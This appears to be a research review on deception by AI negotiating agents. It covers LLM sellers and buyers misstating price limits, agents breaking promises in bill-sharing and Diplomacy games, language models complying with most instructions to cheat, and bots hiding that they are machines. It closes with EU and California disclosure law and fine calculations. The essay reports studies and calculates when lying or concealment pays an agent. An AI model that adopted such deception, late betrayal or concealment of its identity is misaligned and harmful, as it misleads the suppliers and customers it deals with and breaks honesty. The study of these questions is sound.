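Language models don't always deceive when it is profitable. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a seller earns $4 from an honest sale of a high-quality good and $6 from passing off a low-quality one as high-quality, if nobody challenges it. With only a reputation system to restrain them, sellers would earn the most by deceiving every time, but the language models didn't always do so.

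Agents can break most of their promises without anyone losing by it. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of five identical agents played a game in which diners share a bill, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their commitments and GPT agents broke 96.7%. But the Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, and each earned 2.99 points a round. The GPT agents all ordered the expensive dish and each earned 2.00.

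### Can a language model judge a lie?

Other language models produced nearly all of these lie counts and honesty scores. Zhu and colleagues checked their model judges most carefully. They had eight models count lies in the same transcripts, and the agreement between them was only 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two people also counted lies in 96 transcripts. The best judge, GPT-5, had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the two people's counts, and the worst had 0.21. The two people's counts had a correlation of 0.64 with each other, so part of the problem is that lies in bargaining are hard to define.

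GPT-5.2, which judged the grocery agents, did fairly well in this test, with a correlation of 0.72. However, Zhu and colleagues gave it detailed rules, under which an offer by itself is never a lie and vague phrases such as "budget is tight" don't count. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave it only a short description of each score, with no rule about offers, and they report no comparison with human judges. GPT-5.2's scores for the grocery agents were not always consistent. The buyer that could supposedly find water for well under $4 got a 1, as if the claim were technically true. A rice seller got a 0 for calling $2.65 the market rate, when the seller's market alternative was $2.08 and the buyer's was $2.58.

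GPT-5.2 was also judging itself and a closely related model, GPT-5.5. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT judges were slightly harsher on GPT models than other judges were, while Claude and Grok judges were more lenient towards models from their own families. These biases barely changed Zhu and colleagues' ranking of the models, but the grocery agents differed only slightly in honesty, so even a small bias could affect how they compare.

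Judging deception would be easier if experimenters counted only claims they can check against a number. A seller that says it cannot go below $2.30 when its floor is $1.32 has lied by any definition. But this count would miss most of the agents' deception, because they mislead more often than they lie.

### Why people might respond differently

A machine opponent may be much easier to exploit than a person. The untrained buyers that paid more than their ceiling could have bought the same goods for less elsewhere, and few shoppers would overlook that. Larger models make this mistake less often. In Zhu and colleagues' tournament, even the worst model stayed within its limit in 95% of cases. But *Who Should Know What?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept offers that would have lost it money. Language models also refused fewer offers than people did in Qian and colleagues'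 chip-trading game.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones who had talked to an AI sales agent on a matchmaking platform, using records of who paid. It warns that tests with simulated customers make pressure tactics look more effective than they are. An agent trained on such customers could learn to pressure and mislead because this works in the simulation, then lose sales with real people. The conclusions of *Sell More, Play Less* also changed with the choice of simulated customer.

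The groceries cost at most $5, and people might accept a baker's story about the price of flour but check a similar story about a car. The size of the stakes probably affects a model less, since it doesn't keep the money. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also wrote scenarios with goods worth up to $10,000, but they ran their experiments only on the cheapest tier.

The grocery agents' rules also made bluffing unusually safe. A deal was always possible, and the agents could infer this from what they were told about the price ranges, so a buyer that suspected a lie still had a good reason to keep talking. Real suppliers sometimes can't meet a buyer's price, so a seller that lies about its lowest price can convince the buyer that no deal is possible. The grocery agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so a seller caught lying lost nothing in later ones.

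### A test with people

An experiment could measure how much a lie earns from people by having a program make the same sequence of offers to every buyer while a language model writes the accompanying messages. One group would read the lowest price the seller would really accept, another would read a figure that was too high by a fixed amount, and a third would read nothing about it. The third group is the fairest comparison for the lie, because few sellers volunteer their lowest price.

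The buyers would need real money at stake. The experimenters could tell each buyer privately what the good is worth to her and pay her the difference between that value and the price. In some negotiations the seller's floor should be above the buyer's value, so that walking away is sometimes right. Buyers could also earn a small bonus for accurately guessing the floor before and after the claim. If the lie raised the price without changing their guesses, it would have worked by pressuring buyers rather than by changing what they believed.

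If the seller's share of the surplus, counting failed deals as zero, has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the experiment would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain from lying. It would need about 2,700 per group to detect a gain of 1.9 points, the size of the association found in bargaining between machines. Telling half the buyers in each group that the seller is a machine could also show whether people believe a machine's claims less when they know what it is. Detecting a difference between the effect of lying on buyers who were told and on those who weren't would take about four times as many people in all, if that difference were as large as the effect of lying itself.

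The effect of training for profit needs a different comparison. People could bargain with the trained and untrained versions of a model. Half would see the model's messages as well as its prices, and the rest would see only the prices. If training raised the model's profit by the same amount in both groups, the extra profit came from its offers.

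## Does deception still pay when people learn and choose their partners?

The payoff comparisons so far cover only a single deal, but most suppliers expect to negotiate with the same customer again next year. If they find out that an agent misled them, they can refuse its next offer, warn other suppliers or sell to someone else. They can also draw conclusions from what an agent chooses not to tell them. Any of these responses can cause a lie that was profitable in one deal to lose money overall.

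### Caught in a lie

In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000) studied how people treat a liar they have to deal with again. They had 110 pairs of American business students play four ultimatum games for $27, $47, $25 and $13. The players exchanged typed messages, and a responder who refused an offer got $1 to $5. In some pairs the responder knew only that the sum was between $10 and $50, so a proposer dividing $47 could claim to have $20.

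After two games, the experimenters told some of these responders the true sums. Everyone had expected the experiment to end there, but the pairs then played two more games in the same roles. The table shows the results of the third game for responders who had not known the sums.

| Proposer's conduct in the first two games | Did the responder learn the true sums? | Average offer | Offers accepted |
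|---|---|---|---|
| Misled the responder | Yes | 50% | 36% |
| Misled the responder | No | 45% | 79% |
| Did not mislead | Yes | 47% | 77% |
| Did not mislead | No | 45% | 82% |

Responders turned down most exposed liars, even though those liars offered half the money. The groups were small, with 11 exposed liars and 14 undetected ones, but chance alone would produce so large a gap in acceptance between them only about one time in twenty.

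If accepted and refused offers were about the same size, an exposed liar earned roughly $4.50 on average from the later $25 game, and an undetected one earned nearly $11. In the $47 game, proposers offered 45% to responders who knew the sum and about 38% to those who didn't, a difference of about $3. This is only a rough guide to the value of a lie, because the 38% average includes proposers who kept quiet as well as those who lied. Still, getting caught cost a liar about twice that difference in a single later game.

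Responders lost money by punishing the lie. Those who discovered it earned an average of $6.45 in the third game, while those who never discovered it earned $11.05. Refusing didn't get them better treatment later either, since responders who refused in the third game earned slightly less in the fourth than those who had accepted. They probably acted out of anger, so a firm can't assume that people will tolerate a lie just because punishing it costs them money.

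The liars thought they were playing only two games, so the experiment doesn't show whether the prospect of punishment would have kept them honest. They were also all people rather than artificial agents, but *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) cites earlier research in which people retaliated against robots that had betrayed their trust about as much as against people who had done the same.

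In the earlier desk example, the seller claimed a floor of $80 when it was $60, and the lie earned her an average of $2 more per buyer. Suppose every buyer returns once for a deal that would earn the seller $20, and buyers who have discovered the lie refuse it half the time, roughly as in the experiment. Each discovery then costs her an average of $10, so lying loses money if more than one buyer in five finds out. With five such deals per buyer, the threshold falls to one in 25.

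In business, nobody reveals the other side's true numbers after two deals, so a buyer may never learn the lowest price a seller would have accepted. Repeated dealing therefore discourages lies that later events expose, such as an invented rival bid, more than lies about a reservation price. A program that negotiates with thousands of suppliers may also face a risk that an individual salesperson doesn't, because a supplier who catches it lying has reason to suspect that it lied to the others.

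### Choosing between a person and a machine

Responders in Boles's experiment rated their interest in dealing again with proposers who had misled them at 4.9 out of 9, compared with 6.1 for other proposers. They could not choose their partners, but customers often can.

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, studied partner choice in three experiments with 975 people. Their conference paper, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, describes the game in detail. In each round, a "selector" has 10 points and can keep them or give them to one of two candidates. Points given to a candidate triple, and the candidate decides how many of the 30 to return. Before choosing, the selector can ask each candidate a question and read the replies. The same three players never meet twice, so no candidate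 can build a personal reputation.

In some groups, half of the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bots returned an average of 19.1 points, and the people in those groups returned 11.4. A selector who always chose a bot would therefore have nearly doubled her 10 points, while choosing a person was barely better than keeping them.

Selectors who didn't know about the bots missed this opportunity. When they invested, they chose a person 53% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. They could have told bots from people by the length of their replies, which averaged 120 characters for bots and 48 for people. Instead, they gave people credit for the bots' generosity. By the ninth round, they expected people to return 13.7 points, but people returned 9.7. They also consistently expected too little from the bots.

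In a second experiment, everyone knew that some candidates might be bots, and half the groups also saw labels showing which ones were. Selectors who saw the labels chose bots less often at first, but over the ten rounds they came to choose bots more often than they chose people, because the labels let them learn how each kind of candidate behaved.

When people don't know that an agent is a machine, they don't give machines credit if it treats them well. By the same reasoning, they could blame human negotiators if it treats them badly. Concealment would then appeal most to firms whose agents behave worse than people do. Jiang and colleagues tested only generous bots, so they didn't observe what happens when a hidden bot treats people badly.

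However, an agent can win more business and still earn less. A bot that returned 19.1 points kept 10.9, while a person who returned 11.4 kept 18.6. Suppose a hidden agent copied the people and won half of its contests, earning an average of 9.3 points. A disclosed agent as generous as GPT-4o would have to win 85% of its contests to match it. An agent trying to make money would probably give back less, and would then have to learn how much generosity overcomes people's initial reluctance.

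Disclosure looks much better in these results than in those for S++, the learning program that people kept at a disadvantage for 50 rounds once they knew it was a machine. One likely reason is that Jiang's selectors could compare bots with people in every round, while people who played S++ had only one partner each. Jiang's bots were also far more generous than people, so selectors had a large difference to notice.

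The labels identified candidates only as bots or people, so selectors learned about bots in general. If real customers also judge machines as a group, other firms' cheating agents will hurt the reputation of a firm whose agent is honest. That firm would do better to disclose both that its agent is a bot and which firm it represents, so that customers can tell it apart from the others.

An agent that discloses it is a bot also needs a way to protect itself. In Harrell and Traeger's first experiment, 2,053 Americans played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner that they believed was either a bot or a person. The odds that participants cooperated were about 65% lower with a supposed bot, which would turn a 60% chance of cooperation into about 34%. When the partner always cooperated, participants increasingly took advantage of it if they thought it was a bot. Harrell and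 Traeger found no widening gap between supposed bots and supposed people when the partner played tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the participant's last move.

Disclosure also made people less cooperative with their next human partner, an effect that doesn't appear in the agent's earnings. After ten rounds, participants played with a new person. The odds of cooperating were about half as high for those who thought they had been playing a bot as for those who thought they had been playing a person. Harrell and Traeger adjusted for how each participant had behaved in the first ten rounds, so a habit of defecting doesn't fully explain the difference.

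### What can people infer from silence?

Even if people never catch an agent deceiving them, they may learn something from what it doesn't disclose. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how such inferences can force nearly everyone to reveal the truth.

Suppose five firms have bots that return 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 points in a game like Jiang's. Each firm can publish an audited record of its bot at no cost, and customers prefer bots they expect to return more. If nobody publishes, customers expect the average, which is 15. The firms with the 20- and 25-point bots beat that average, so they publish. Customers now expect only 10 from a bot without a record, so the firm with the 15-point bot publishes too. The average for the remaining two falls to 7.5, and the firm with the 10-point bot publishes. Customers can then work out that the only firm that hasn't published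 has the worst bot. Economists call this process unravelling.

Silence reveals less when an agent is hiding that it is a machine, because people don't usually announce that they are human. Ana, from the earlier example, demands 10% more from a known machine. Agents with an accuracy below 0.58 earn more from her by disclosing that they are machines, while more accurate agents earn more by hiding it. Suppose she might meet any of 100 negotiators, of whom 50 are people, 25 are less accurate agents and 25 are more accurate ones. If nobody discloses, a silent negotiator has a 50% chance of being a machine. If the less accurate agents disclose, 25 of the 75 silent negotiators are machines, so the chance falls to one in three.

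The honest agents have therefore made it easier for the others to pass as people. If Ana raises her demands in proportion to her suspicion, a skilled agent keeps two-thirds of the benefit of concealment instead of half. Ana can infer that any machine still posing as a person is good at judging what she will accept, but this helps her only if she can spot the machine some other way.

Unravelling would expose the hidden agents if people could prove they were human. The 50 people would have a reason to do so, since Ana treats people better than machines. Only the 25 skilled agents would then stay silent, and Ana would treat their silence as an admission. So how well machines can hide depends partly on what human negotiators can prove about themselves. A typed assurance wouldn't be enough, because a machine can type the same thing.

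The process can also stop early if proof is costly. If an audit costs a firm as much as it would gain from customers expecting six more points from its bot, the firms with the 20-point and 25-point bots still publish. Customers then expect 10 points from the rest. Publishing would raise their expectations of the 15-point bot by only five points, so its firm stays silent, and customers can't tell whether a silent firm's bot returns 5, 10 or 15 points.

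The argument also assumes that people know there is something to disclose. A supplier who has never heard of negotiating software won't wonder why the other side hasn't mentioned being human. Silence is also harder to interpret when people's tastes differ. If some suppliers prefer machines and others avoid them, an agent that doesn't know which kind of supplier it faces may stay silent, even though it would disclose to those who prefer machines.

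Finally, people may not make the necessary inference. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), an earlier paper on the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, reports that in one game 73% of participants trusted a person with money, while 62% trusted ChatGPT. But when participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they could expect to earn as much together across the games as people who knew they were playing each other.

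The experimenters decided who would know, so participants had no reason to think that a partner was hiding anything. They did have reason to consider that ChatGPT might be deciding, but they apparently adjusted little for that chance. If customers behave the same way, a firm can stay silent for a long time before anyone holds the silence against it.

### Broken agreements between machines

An agent can also deceive people about what it will do, by making a promise and then breaking it. The most detailed study of how retaliation affects this kind of deception is *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022). The players in it were all artificial agents, which could make agreements with each other. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate before each turn and then all move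 at once, so anyone can break an agreement without warning.

The agents made agreements without using ordinary language. In one version, two agents could agree not to attack each other for a turn. In the other, they could agree on the exact moves each would make. They chose agreements by simulating the next turn and looking for a deal that made the product of their gains high, as in Nash's bargaining solution. When these agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't.

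Kramár and colleagues then allowed some agents to break their agreements. Before each move, these "deviators" worked out their best action, assuming their partner would keep the agreement. Against agents that always kept their agreements, deviators won two to three times as often.

Retaliation removed most of this advantage. Some agents simply stopped negotiating with any player that broke an agreement, which either greatly reduced the deviators' lead or reversed it. Others punished the offender for the rest of the game by choosing the moves that maximised

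own chance of winning − offender's chance of winning

When these punishing agents were in the majority, deviators won much less often than they did.

A more careful deviator did better. Kramár and colleagues tuned one to play against six punishing agents by adjusting how much it had to gain before breaking an agreement and how weak the others had to be before it would risk their retaliation. The tuned agent kept more than 99% of its agreements and won 1% to 2% more often than the punishing agents. In the few games where it broke its word, it did so late, on average around turn 82 of 101 in the version with non-aggression agreements. It won more than half of those games, compared with one in seven for an average player.

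Punishment made this agent's promises almost entirely reliable, but the other players could infer little from its long record of honesty about what it would do once they could no longer punish it. A supplier could also be misled by a procurement agent's years of keeping its word. The risk is greatest when the supplier has come to depend on the customer, or when the customer already plans to leave.

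Retaliation worked well in Diplomacy partly because everyone could see a broken agreement on the next turn. A firm that promises to pay in 30 days and pays in 60 is just as easy to catch. An agent that lies about the highest price it would pay is much harder to catch, so the threat of retaliation would deter such lies less.

Punishment also left the agents that carried it out worse off. Kramár and colleagues found that if these agents could keep learning, they might stop punishing or start breaking agreements themselves. The students in Boles's experiment punished liars on their own, but a firm that uses software to negotiate with other firms' software would have to decide to accept the losses from punishing.

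### When people copy what works

Individual agents can also change what people expect from each other. Cimpeanu and Stewart's one-off comparison of disclosure and concealment keeps each person's offer and threshold fixed, but in another part of their paper, people adjust both by copying others who earn more.

Cimpeanu and Stewart simulate 100 people who repeatedly play the ultimatum game, with machines as partners in a tenth of their games. Nobody knows which partners are machines. The machines try to offer each person exactly her threshold, and they accept larger offers more often, following the acceptance curve f described earlier. Without machines, copying drives both offers and thresholds to zero. With machines, the population can end up in one of three states, depending partly on where it starts.

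One is general fairness, in which people offer and demand the same share *r*. If f′ is the slope of the acceptance curve and γ is the share of games played with machines, this share satisfies

(1 − *r*)·f′(*r*) = f(*r*) + (1 − γ)/γ

The left side is what a proposer gains from a slightly larger offer because machines accept it more often. The right side is what the larger offer costs her. She pays more to machines that accept and to people, whom she meets nine times as often as machines when γ is 0.1.

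The machines' acceptance curve has to be very steep to offset that loss. With the curve centred on 25% of the pie, the equation has no solution unless θ is at least about 51, roughly five times the value that Cimpeanu and Stewart use in their honesty calculations. The result is also only loosely "fair", since at θ = 100 people settle on giving each other about 27%.

The population can also become selfish in general, with offers and thresholds at zero, as it would without the machines. Alternatively, people can become fair towards machines only. Since the machines pay people whatever they demand, people with higher thresholds earn more, and thresholds rise until people refuse each other's offers and make deals only with machines.

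People are probably less likely to end up being fair only towards machines in practice than in the model. With θ = 10, people's offers settle at about $4.10 out of $10, while their thresholds rise to $5, the highest the simulation allows, so they make no deals with each other. Anyone who lowered her threshold to $4.10 would accept everyone's offers and earn several times as much when responding. The simulated people never discover this because they change their offers or thresholds by only five cents at a time. Real people in that position would surely try larger changes. Cimpeanu and Stewart also find that this outcome disappears if the machines' acceptance curve is centred on an even split.

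A firm might have little reason to teach people fairness. An agent with an accuracy of 0.9 earns $9.00 over two ten-dollar games with completely selfish people, because they accept its offers of almost nothing. If people settle on 27%, it earns about $8.84. Only an agent with an accuracy below about 0.84 earns more from the fairer people.

All of these outcomes depend on people not recognising the machines. If people did recognise them, they could make different offers to machines and people, so what they learned from machines might never affect how they treat each other.

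In the repeated donation game described earlier, disclosure usually leaves the agent with fewer acceptable strategies, because fewer splits suit both sides when people demand more. With a threshold of 40%, a person's share has to fall between 40% and 50%. If she demands a tenth more from a known machine, it has to fall between 44% and 50%. But the shortage would hurt an agent that searched for a good strategy much less than one that picked at random, and a computer can search through a great many strategies.

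### Should a fair machine give or refuse?

Song and colleagues ask what kind of machine is best at spreading fairness. In their model, 100 people always make offers and another 100 always respond, just as buyers and sellers usually keep their roles. Each offer is either half of the pie or 10%, and each responder demands one of these shares. People copy higher earners in the same role, and they copy machines as readily as they copy other people.

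Machines that refuse anything below half spread fairness much better than machines that always offer half. In a ten-dollar game, a machine that always offers half gives $5 even to responders who would accept $1. Those responders also collect the $1 offers that stricter responders refuse, so they always do at least as well as the stricter ones. But a machine that refuses low offers reduces what selfish proposers earn.

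A machine that predicts each responder's threshold can also reward people for being strict, by offering $5 only to those who demand it and $1 to the rest. Song and colleagues report that when people almost always copy whoever earns more, a fair population requires about 58 machines that refuse low offers but only about eight that predict thresholds.

Those numbers describe where the population spends its time in the very long run, with rare random changes of strategy, so they don't mean that eight machines would soon convert a selfish population. If all 100 human proposers offer $1, a responder who holds out for $5 earns an average of 37 cents a game with eight predicting machines, while one who accepts low offers earns $1. The table uses the model's payoffs to show how many machines it would take for fairness to earn more than selfishness in a completely selfish population.

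| Type of machine | Machines needed in the long run, as reported | Machines needed before fairness pays |
|---|---|---|
| Always offers half | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| Refuses less than half | About 58 | More than 80 |
| Predicts thresholds | About 8 | More than 25 |

The ranking stays the same, but Song and colleagues give the predicting machines an unrealistic advantage by assuming they are never wrong. A fallible machine sometimes offers $1 to a strict responder, who refuses it, and $5 to someone who would have taken $1. Both mistakes weaken the reward for being strict. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the number needed before fairness pays rises from 25 to 32. At 72%, the rough accuracy of the better language models in Shapira and colleagues' bargaining data, it rises to about 68, and below 56% no number is enough.

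How well the predicting machines work also depends more on the sums at stake than it does for the simpler machines. Across a wide range of settings, the predicting machines produced almost complete fairness in about half of the cases. The simpler machines did so in about 88%, but many of those cases combined generous machines with ones that refused low offers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

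Some experimental evidence suggests that generous machines don't make people more generous. In Jiang's first experiment, people in groups with hidden bots returned 11.4 points on average, compared with 12.3 in groups without bots, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After each round, the human candidates saw how much a rival bot had chosen to return, though they weren't told it was a bot. But they only watched this generosity, which was meant for the selector. Harrell and Traeger's participants dealt with their partner directly, and its behaviour did carry over to how they treated the next person. Those whose partner had always cooperated or played tit-for-tat were more cooperative with a stranger afterwards than those whose partner had moved at random.

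## Can law and design make honesty the more profitable choice?

Whoever deploys an agent decides what it is for, so a remedy has to apply to firms as well as to software. A manager who would never lie to a supplier might still deploy an agent that does, especially if she never has to put the lie into words herself.

### What principals ask for

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how people behave when a program can cheat for them. Participants watched ten die rolls and, for each roll, earned the reported number in cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so complete honesty paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

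| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| By giving the program a number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing the examples that trained the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Two experiments with a total of 1,398 Americans gave nearly identical results. People who wrote rules had to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a 6 whenever the die showed a 2, while people who turned the dial towards profit could leave the details to the program. The 15% is a strict count, because anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from "maximize accuracy" counted as dishonest. The general pattern held when Köbis and colleagues measured the size of the overstatement instead.

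In the die task, only lying could raise the profit. A procurement agent can also earn more by making better offers, so a firm that asks it for the lowest price hasn't asked for anything improper, but the agent may lie anyway. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded their grocery agents only for profit, the agents' honesty scores fell.

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions for the die task in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for at least some cheating, whether the agent was a person or a machine. In this task and a similar one about evading tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. A firm that orders a human buyer to invent a rival bid therefore risks a refusal, which it might avoid by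 using software. The four models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked 741 Americans to imagine negotiating over something important, such as a house, and to rate from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to authorise various tactics. People who imagined programming an agent gave the deceptive tactics an average of 4.17, and people who imagined negotiating for themselves gave them 3.86. These tactics included keeping quiet about one's real limit and showing anger to win concessions. People approved of withholding information much more than of misrepresentation (5.09 against 3.69), so the averages don't mean that most of them wanted an agent to lie outright.

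De Melo and colleagues had found that people who program an agent treat others more fairly than people who bargain in person. The two findings may be compatible, because someone can want an agent to make fair offers and still let it hide or distort what it knows.

People's approval of deception depended partly on their experience. Experienced negotiators approved of it more than novices did when they imagined negotiating for themselves, but experience made little difference when they imagined programming an agent. In another experiment, 190 people chose their agent's tactics, bargained for ten minutes with an agent that supposedly represented someone else, and then chose again. Average approval of deception fell from 4.30 to 3.99 among those who faced a fair opponent and rose from 4.10 to 4.32 among those who faced a tough one. The rise alone was not statistically significant, but the difference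 between the two groups' changes was.

None of the opponents had lied, and their being polite or rude made no clear difference. If real principals react the same way, one firm's hard bargaining makes other firms more willing to deceive. The tough agents also earned more, 36.6 points against 32.0, so a firm has little reason to bargain less hard just to keep others honest.

### When must an agent say that it is a machine?

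In the European Union, the duty to disclose chatbots and agents under Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as scheduled. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only extra time, until 2 December, was for marking AI-generated content from systems already on the market.

The provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or has it developed and markets or uses it under its own name, must design the system so that people who interact with it directly learn that it is AI, unless this is obvious. Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July apply this duty to agents "negotiating or concluding contracts". Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for by the first interaction at the latest. It must do so even when the person it deals with represents a company,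 so a supplier's sales manager has the same protection as a shopper. It must also disclose that it is artificial when someone asks or seems likely to be confused about it. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the agent an "assistant".

The guidelines limit the exception for obvious cases to situations where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. Their example is an internal procurement assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI, but an outside supplier may not know. A firm can also avoid the duty by having an employee properly review the AI's messages and send them as the supplier's main contact. The rule doesn't cover two agents that bargain with each other if their messages never reach a person.

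The guidelines are not binding, as Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes, and they go slightly further than the law. Two lawyers at Stibbe point out in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* that the Act covers systems "intended" to interact with people, while the guidelines cover agents "capable" of it. The difference hardly matters for an agent built to haggle with suppliers, but it could matter for one that was built to trade with other software and ends up emailing a person.

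California's rule is older and weaker. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California if the user meets all of these conditions:

- The user intends to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity.
- The purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
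- The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

A clear and conspicuous disclosure removes liability under this section. A purchasing bot that signs its messages "Linda" and makes only truthful offers might also avoid liability, because it misleads the supplier about who is writing but arguably not about the message's content. The law may also not cover a private supplier portal, because it defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and applications.

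A bill to close much of this gap, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), would have required a bot to identify itself when it first communicates and to answer truthfully when asked, but it stalled in committee in August 2025. Another California law, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*. It bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue from presenting a customer-service chatbot as human, and requires disclosure wherever a reasonable person would probably be misled. Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026) lists exemptions for certain exclusively business-to-business communications, so the law probably won't help many suppliers.

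By December 2026, no fine or judgment for hiding a bargaining agent seems to have become public under either the European rule or California's law. The European rule was then only four months old. California's law had been in force since July 2019, but private individuals can't sue under it.

### The lies that the law allows

Disclosure rules don't cover lies about the lowest price an agent would take, and American law often tolerates such lies. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. But under Comment 2 to the rule, estimates of price or value and statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact, given the usual conventions of negotiation. A lawyer whose client would take $60 can therefore usually say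 that the client won't go below $80.

The rule governs only lawyers, but courts draw a similar line in fraud cases, where the person suing must usually show that she reasonably relied on a false statement of fact. Claims about costs and rival offers count as statements of fact. The Association's ethics committee said in 2006, for example, that an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit will cost $100 per worker while knowing that it will cost $20. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corporation* (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had invented a rival offer to get a higher rent.

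By these standards, the grocery seller that claimed it couldn't go below $2.30 for bread, when its floor was $1.32, would probably be safe. So would the seller that called $1.95 a "fair price", since that is an opinion. The buyer that claimed most stores sold the same water for well under $4 would be at greater legal risk, because this is a factual claim about the market.

There are two practical reasons to tolerate false claims about a negotiator's limit. Experienced negotiators rarely take them at face value, and a person's limit can change during the talks, so it is hard to prove what she would have accepted when she made the claim. The second reason is weaker for software, because a firm like Walmart sets its agent's limits before the talks begin and the system can keep a record of them. If an agent said "I cannot go below $80" when its recorded limit was $60, it would leave evidence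 that a human negotiator would not.

The European Commission's guidelines already set a stricter standard for AI agents than the Model Rules set for lawyers on disclosing whom they represent. Under Comment 2, a negotiator may ordinarily also misstate whether there is an undisclosed principal, unless hiding the principal would amount to fraud. The Commission's guidelines require an AI agent to name its principal every time.

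### Who answers for the agent's lie?

A program has no money and can't be sued, so anyone it misleads has to bring a claim against the firm behind it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot wrongly advised that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after their trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Digital Watch's *UK's CMA sets AI consumer law guidance* reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also considers businesses responsible under consumer law for what their AI agents do, even when another company supplies the tool.

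Fraud is harder to prove against a firm, because it generally requires that someone knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. A manager who ordered the agent to invent a rival bid clearly knew, but one who set only a profit target, like the people who turned the dial in Köbis's experiment, can say she never asked for a lie. This defence weakens as false claims accumulate in the agent's records and the firm keeps using the agent. Without proving fraud, the deceived supplier may still be able to claim damages for a careless false statement, and American contract law often lets her cancel a contract she signed because of a material falsehood, even if the other side believed it.

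California's law applies to whoever uses the bot, which would be the buyer. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act applies to the provider, which is often a software vendor, so a firm could profit from hiding its use of a bot while the vendor pays the fine. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU adopted the Act before agents came into wide use and that it faces significant obstacles in governing them. They also point to questions about agents in contract, tort and agency law, which governs what one party may do on another's behalf.

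### How large must a fine be?

Ana, from the earlier worked case, makes the same offers to a machine as to a person, but when splitting ten dollars she demands at least $4.40 from a machine and only $4 from a person. An agent that hides that it is a machine and reads her with accuracy α = 0.7 earns an average of $4.20 from its own proposals. If it discloses, its accuracy rises to 0.73, but it keeps only $5.60 of each deal instead of $6, so it averages about $4.09. Concealment therefore earns it about 11 cents more, or 0.011 of the ten dollars.

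Suppose *d* is the chance that an authority catches and fines a hidden agent, *F* is the fine, and *S* is the sum the two sides divide. Concealment no longer pays when

*d* × *F* > 0.0112 × *S*

California's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). The table shows how likely a $2,500 fine has to be to make honesty more profitable than deception, if each negotiation counts as one violation.

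| Sum to divide | Gain from hiding | Chance of a fine that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 11 cents | About 1 in 22,000 |
| $10,000 | $112 | 4.5% |
| $100,000 | $1,120 | 45% |
| $1 million | $11,200 | No chance is high enough |

The sum at stake is the surplus, which is usually much smaller than the contract price. A fixed fine therefore easily deters concealment in small deals but fails in very large ones, where the remaining deterrence would have to come from the risk of losing the customer or the contract.

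The fine also has to be larger for more accurate agents. Without a penalty, disclosure to Ana is more profitable than concealment only for agents with an accuracy below 0.58. Each 1% of the sum added to the expected penalty raises that cut-off by about 0.10. Concealment gains 3% of the sum at an accuracy of 0.9, nearly three times as much as at 0.7, and 4% for a perfectly accurate agent. An expected penalty above 4% would therefore make disclosure to Ana more profitable for every agent.

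How courts count violations matters at least as much as the size of the fine. In Luo's sales experiment, disclosure cut purchases by about 80%. If it did the same in an online sales chat where a hidden bot earns $1 per conversation, hiding the bot would gain the firm 80 cents each time. A $2,500 fine would cancel that gain if each conversation had about a one in 3,000 chance of being fined. But if the court treated 100,000 conversations as a single violation, the firm would gain $80,000 and risk only $2,500.

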